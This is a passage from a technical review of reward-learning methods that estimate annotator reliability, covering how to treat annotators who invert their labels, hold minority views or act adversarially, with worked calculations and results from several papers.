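The pair with the most certain winner gets a lower agreement score than the unanimous pair, even though a unanimous vote should lower our confidence when one of the voters is an inverter. The practical effect is modest because RGPO compresses the scores, so that with the default setting 0.70 and 1.00 become training weights of 0.80 and 0.88. A developer could remove the inconsistency by basing the weight on confidence in the inferred winner instead of on agreement.

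RGPO's reliability score also fails to distinguish inverters from people who guess at random. It averages the share of correct reports over the three possible true answers (A, B or a tie), so a random guesser scores one third. So does someone who reports every tie correctly but reverses every other preference. On MultiPref, the average score was 0.646, but some annotators scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that most of them had labelled very few pairs, which makes their scores unreliable. The full confusion matrices would show whether any of the others were inverting, because guessing and inverting produce very different matrices.

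### What RGPO's results say about inverters

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on MultiPref, which has four labels for each of 10,461 pairs. For Llama-3-8B with DPO, RGPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.55% to 38.30%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, from 43.7% to 46.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate by about one point but lowered the Arena-Hard win rate by about the same amount.

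Most of the first gain came from the inferred preferences. Llama-3-8B reached 37.48% without the agreement weights but only 35.77% without the inferred preferences. However, RGPO also classified 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a majority vote, and removed them from training. Much of the improvement could therefore come from dropping ambiguous pairs rather than from handling unreliable annotators better. Huang and colleagues don't report how often RGPO reversed a majority because it treated someone's votes as evidence for the opposite choice.

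They also used HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators, so they treated everyone whose label came first in a pair's list as one annotator, everyone whose label came second as another, and so on. If the order of the list is unrelated to who gave the label, an inverter's answers would be scattered over all these artificial annotators, and RGPO couldn't identify the inverter. The gains on HelpSteer2 therefore can't be evidence about individual inverters.

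Neither RE-PO nor RGPO reports training a language model with annotators known to invert. Researchers could test this with MultiPref by reversing every label from a random quarter of its 227 annotators, then comparing equal weighting, dropping the reversed annotators, flipping their labels back, and estimating reliability without being told who was reversed. The results would depend heavily on the number of labels per pair. With four labels, the reversed ones would be in the majority on about 5% of pairs and tied on 21%, so a simple majority vote would prevent much of the damage. Keeping only one label per pair would come closer to the control tasks, since a quarter of the pairs would then have only a reversed label. RE-PO could still estimate each annotator's reliability through the shared language model, but RGPO could not, because it cannot compare annotators when each pair has only one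 vote.

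## When inverting an annotator's labels is the wrong response

Reversing an annotator's labels helps only if the reversed labels are closer to what the project is meant to capture. A negative reliability estimate doesn't guarantee this. Annotators can get one by inverting their preferences on a single subject, by holding different values, or by chance when they have labelled very little.

### Occasional and weak inversion

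TriTrust-PBRL reverses the labels of weak but consistent inverters and reduces the influence of occasional ones. The table compares these results from Hosseini and colleagues with the reliability that would best fit each annotator. Every test included three reliable annotators and used 200 random seeds. The occasional inverters answered like a reliable annotator when they were not inverting their preferences.

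| Fourth annotator | Correct answers at a gap of 2 | Best-fitting reliability at that gap | Where the estimate settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always inverts (β = −1) | 12% | −1 | Strongly negative |
| Weak inverter (β = −0.5) | 27% | −0.5 | Negative, but weaker |
| Weaker inverter (β = −0.25) | 38% | −0.25 | Weaker still |
| Inverts half the time | 50% | 0 | Near zero |
| Inverts a quarter of the time | 69% | 0.40 | Slightly positive |

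(The second and third columns are calculations; the last gives the experimental result.)

Training that started from a zero reward found the true direction in every run, and all five estimates are sensible. An annotator who inverts their preferences a quarter of the time is still right more often than wrong, so reversing all their labels would make the data worse.

The signed model nevertheless gives this last annotator too little weight on clear pairs. As with misclicks, errors on easy comparisons lower the best-fitting reliability, from 0.40 at a gap of 2 to 0.14 at a gap of 8. The channel's correctness probability stays at 0.75, so the channel is the better choice for occasional inversion.

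A developer should also avoid acting on early estimates. The estimated reliability of the annotator who inverted their preferences a quarter of the time briefly dipped below zero before settling at a positive value. Later updates can undo the effect of a wrong sign when the data set is fixed, but in preference-based reinforcement learning, the reward may already have changed the behaviour that annotators judge next.

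Inversion that comes in blocks is easier to recover. Suppose an annotator misreads the scale for 120 labels, then notices and reads it correctly for another 80. If they are right 10% of the time before the change and 90% after it, they are right on 84 of the 200 labels, or 42%. A single reliability for all 200 would be slightly negative, so the model would reverse the last 80 labels, which are mostly right, along with the first 120. Treating the two periods as two annotators solves this. If the reward model is right on 80% of pairs, it takes about 30 labels to tell an inverter from someone who is guessing, and each period has more than that.

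### Inversion on some subjects only

An annotator may read the helpfulness scale correctly and the harmfulness scale backwards. If 70% of their labels concern helpfulness and every pair has a gap of 2, the best single reliability is 0.31. The model then gives too little weight to the helpfulness labels and treats the inverted harmfulness labels as correct. If only 30% of the labels concerned helpfulness, the reliability would be −0.31 and the model would reverse the correct helpfulness labels. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that one number per annotator doesn't capture this dependence on context.

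The alternative is to let the reliability vary with the comparison. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, replace the fixed coefficient with a function of the pair:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(β(A, B) × (r(A) − r(B)))

They simulated four annotators, each an expert on a different region of behaviour. Each annotator's coefficient is highest at the centre of their region and falls towards zero further away. They then trained PEBBLE on two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated robot walk. One version sent each pair to a random annotator, and the others sent it to the annotator with the highest coefficient for it.

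| Who answers | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random annotator | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert annotator | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert annotator, with pairs chosen to suit experts | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

(Mean final score and standard deviation over five runs.)

The walking score more than tripled, and given these standard deviations, the difference between the first two rows is nearly seven standard errors. The difference for pole balancing is only about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain it. The last row uses a sampling rule that favours pairs of similar clips, because nobody is an expert on a pair whose clips come from two different regions. The model may learn little from similar clips alone, so the rule also favours pairs on which several reward models disagree.

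These results show that it helps to know who is good at what, but not that an algorithm can learn it. The simulation gave PEBBLE the true coefficients, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out that this information isn't directly available for real people. None of the coefficients was negative, so the experiment didn't include anyone who inverts their preferences on one subject.

A simpler remedy than inversion may be to send harmfulness questions to people who judge harmfulness well. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman et al., 2026) presents algorithms that choose both when to ask for feedback and whom to ask. They did better than the baselines on recommending papers and on a COVID-19 vaccine testing problem. But redirecting questions can't repair labels already collected.

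Czempin and colleagues' method estimates annotators' expertise from preference data and can let it vary with the situation. As Hosseini and colleagues describe it, the method trains on a fixed data set and uses trusted validation labels to choose which version of the model to keep. Because it doesn't allow negative expertise, it could learn to ignore the harmfulness labels in the example but not to reverse them.

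Allowing negative values for each subject would fix this, but each subject would then need its own anchors or reliable majority to settle the direction, and each estimate would rest on fewer labels. Suppose 100 annotators each give 10 labels on each of 10 subjects, every annotator is right 90% of the time, and the reward model is right on 80% of pairs. An annotator and the model then agree on 74% of pairs. The chance that they agree on fewer than half of the 10 labels for one subject is 2.4%, so about 24 of the 1,000 combinations of annotator and subject would look inverted even though nobody inverts.

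Classification research has faced the same trade-off. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes models that estimate each annotator's expertise on each topic. When there are few labels per topic, a sensible compromise is to start from the annotator's overall reliability and move away from it only as evidence accumulates. The developer could give the overall reliability the weight of 20 labels. If that reliability is 0.8 and the annotator's labels on one topic suggest −0.8, the combined estimate is 0.27 after 10 labels on that topic and −0.40 after 60. The model would start to reverse the labels only once the pattern was well established.

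### Disagreement that isn't error

An annotator with different values can produce the same labels as one who has misread the scale. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer detailed answers and 40 prefer brief ones, each with a reward gap of 2 in favour of their preferred style. Equal weighting learns a gap of 0.31 in favour of detailed answers, which reflects the division fairly well. Dropping the 40 would ignore their view. A signed model instead gives them a reliability of −1, which counts their labels as votes for the answers they reject, and it learns a gap of 2, as if all 100 preferred detail.

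Inverting labels can also do damage on questions where everyone agrees. People who prefer brief answers presumably still want accurate ones. But if most of their comparisons involve differences in length, the model may assign them a negative overall reliability and would then reverse their judgments about accuracy too.

Some tasks, however, have one intended objective. The FaceAge workers had to say which of two people was older, and their preferences had no bearing on the answer. If a project wants a robot to walk, an annotator who consistently chooses the clip in which it falls over isn't expressing a view the project should represent. A developer may also choose a single objective for a language model, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. In each case, the labels are meant to measure that objective, so inverting labels that are consistently backwards corrects them.

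This reply is convincing where the developer can write anchor comparisons that dissenters would also accept as having a right answer, as with arithmetic and walking. It is much weaker for questions such as whether a joke about religion is acceptable, because choosing a "right" answer would already mean taking a side in the dispute. A project that wants to learn what people prefer on such questions shouldn't invert anyone's labels merely because they disagree with the majority.

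Asking the annotator is often the easiest way to find out whether they misread the scale or disagree with the other annotators, which the labels alone can't show. Someone who misread the scale will probably recognise the mistake when shown a few of their own answers and agree to the reversal, while a dissenter will defend the answers. A saboteur might do either, so anchors are still needed.

When people really do disagree, an ordinary reward model isn't a good solution either. *Diverging Preferences* (2025) reports that standard Bradley–Terry reward models and automatic judges fail to account for disagreement between annotators, and that divisive features such as response style strongly influence evaluations of language models. It develops methods for identifying divisive comparisons so that developers can limit how much those comparisons affect training and evaluation. This avoids treating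 a divisive comparison as a clear win for one side, but it doesn't give the minority a model that suits them.

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, look for groups of people instead. Everyone in the crowd judges the same pairs, and a method called the spectral meta-learner assigns each person a weight based on how their answers vary with everyone else's. If we record the answers as +1 and −1, and each answer is correct equally often, the covariance between two people is simply their rate of agreement minus their rate of disagreement. The weights come from the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which is the single set of numbers that best accounts for the whole pattern. The combined label is

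sign(weight₁ × answer₁ + weight₂ × answer₂ + …)

Suppose three people agree with the majority view 90% of the time and a fourth agrees 10% of the time. Their weights are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the fourth person's answers count in reverse in the combined label, exactly as they would in a signed model.

Fabio Parisi and colleagues, who published the spectral meta-learner in 2014, used negative patterns of this kind to identify "cartels", small groups trying to steer the result away from the truth. Chhan and colleagues redefine a cartel as a minority whose feedback consistently differs from the majority's, perhaps because its members have other goals. The mathematics is the same under both definitions, so a developer can't tell from the data alone whether to correct these people's labels or represent their views. Crowd-PrefRL makes it possible to represent them by grouping people by viewpoint,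 and a developer could then train a separate reward model on the minority's original labels.

The evidence for this approach is preliminary. Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, mostly with error rates between 15% and 40%, and assumed that at least a small majority shared one reward. Policies trained on the combined labels usually did better than those trained on majority votes, especially when people's error rates varied widely. Chhan and colleagues describe detecting minority viewpoints only as a proof of concept. Having everyone judge every pair is also expensive, and the same number of labels covers fewer pairs than if each person judged different ones.

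A mixture of several reward models might seem to avoid the need for groups. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, train four reward components, called experts, for control tasks. A router looks at each clip and decides how much each expert contributes to its reward:

reward of a clip = g₁ × (expert 1's reward) + … + g₄ × (expert 4's reward)

The weights g are positive and sum to 1. An extra term in the loss encourages the router to use all four experts. Yuan and colleagues tested the method on human preference labels, including labels from a crowd of 100 annotators. The method had the highest average score in each of three groups of tasks, although no method was best on every task.

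However, the router doesn't use the annotator's identity. If two annotators choose opposite clips from the same pair, PrefMoE still gives each clip one reward and predicts the same probability for both people. It can learn that different criteria matter for different kinds of behaviour, but preserving two opposed views of the same behaviour requires a separate reward for each person or group.

A developer with separate rewards must decide how to use them. An assistant could follow the reward that suits each user, giving brief answers to people who like them. But a single robot shared by everyone needs one policy, so the developer has to choose how much weight each group receives. In the example of 60 people against 40, weighting the two rewards by group size gives detailed answers an advantage of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2, or 0.4. This is close to equal weighting, but the developer can now see and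 change the weights.

### Annotators who follow no fixed rule

Weighting an annotator's labels by a signed reliability assumes that past labels predict future ones. An annotator who answers honestly on some comparisons and dishonestly on others, or who coordinates with other people, may not fit any fixed coefficient. Annotators may also change their behaviour once the project has estimated their reliability.

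Shejole and colleagues cite two works on malicious crowdworkers, *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) by Jacob Steinhardt, Gregory Valiant and Moses Charikar, and *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (2018) by Matthäus Kleindessner and Pranjal Awasthi. An arbitrary adversary is harder to handle than a consistent inverter because its answers need not be wrong most of the time. The success of signed models against simulated inverters therefore doesn't show how well they would handle arbitrary adversaries.

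Limiting each person's influence is safer because it doesn't require predicting what that person will do. Suppose seven reliable annotators and three arbitrary ones vote on the same pair. Six of the reliable annotators choose A and one chooses B, so A leads by five votes. If nobody's vote counts for more than one, the three arbitrary annotators can't overturn that lead, whatever they answer.

Negative weights remove this protection, because the model could invert a reliable annotator's labels by mistake. Each error moves a vote from A to B and reduces the lead by two. After two errors the lead is only one vote, and the three arbitrary annotators can reverse the result. These errors can happen because the model estimates each annotator's reliability from their agreement with a reward that everyone's answers helped to determine.

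When annotators label separate pairs, the developer can't count votes but can still limit how many labels each person contributes and how strongly any label affects the reward. R3M, for example, caps the influence of surprising labels. Neither limit guarantees a correct reward on behaviour that only an arbitrary annotator has judged, so important behaviour needs labels from several people.

These limits discard the information that a consistent inverter would provide. That loss is reasonable if the developer suspects coordinated manipulation, because dropping an unpredictable annotator at worst loses that person's labels, while inverting them could introduce an error wherever the person answered honestly. If the developer does invert someone's labels, mixing anchors into that person's later work would show whether the pattern continues.

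### What a signed model costs when nobody inverts

Estimating reliabilities has a drawback even in an honest crowd, because the model has to learn an extra number for each annotator from the same labels. Shejole and colleagues measured this with simulated workers whose reliabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so some were close to guessing but none were inverters. In the main test, 500 workers compared 100 items, making between 2,000 and 100,000 comparisons in total.

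With few comparisons, BoRaEM, HBTL and CrowdBT ranked the items less accurately than plain Bradley–Terry. Shejole and colleagues call the decline modest and attribute it to the additional parameters. BoRaEM and HBTL did consistently better than CrowdBT up to about 10,000 comparisons. In another test, the researchers kept the total at 25,000 comparisons of 200 items and increased the number of workers from 500 to 8,000, so the average fell from 50 labels each to about three. HTCV, the signed model with normally distributed errors, was the most stable of the reliability models in that test.

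When data are sparse, noisy workers can look like inverters by chance. With 2,000 comparisons and 500 workers, each worker gives four labels on average. A worker with a reliability of 0.5 is right 62% of the time at a gap of 1, so the chance of getting at least three of the four wrong is about 15%. If all 500 workers were like this, about 77 would look like inverters, and a signed model might reverse their labels. With 100,000 comparisons, each worker would give 200 labels on average, and almost no worker would be wrong more often than right.

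Low estimates can mislead for other reasons too. *REALM* (2026), a method for training language models on labels from noisy annotators, estimates each annotator's expertise on a scale from 0 to 1. On four data sets with more than two possible answers, it estimated between 0.81 and 0.99 for a reliable annotator whose true expertise was 0.9. On PIQA, whose questions have only two possible answers, it estimated 0.28 for the reliable annotator. The paper explains that expertise is only weakly identifiable when there are two options. A developer who mistook 0.28 for the probability of a correct label and reversed the annotator's labels would corrupt the most reliable labels in the set.

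Projects have to weigh the harm these methods do in an honest crowd against the protection the methods gave when reliabilities ran from −1 to 1, though few projects should expect that many inverters. If inverters are rare and each person has given only a handful of labels, equal weighting is probably the better starting point.

A developer who wants some protection can make the model require more evidence before it treats an annotator as inverted. The prior should then favour positive reliabilities, which BoRaEM's does not. Suppose the developer believes that one annotator in 100 inverts and the rest are reliable. If the predicted gaps are correct, each label that contradicts a gap of 2 multiplies the odds of inversion by e², or about 7.4, and each label that agrees divides them by the same factor. Starting from odds of 99 to 1 against, the contradictions must outnumber the agreements by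 three before inversion becomes more likely than not. For pairs with a gap of 0.5, the difference must be ten.
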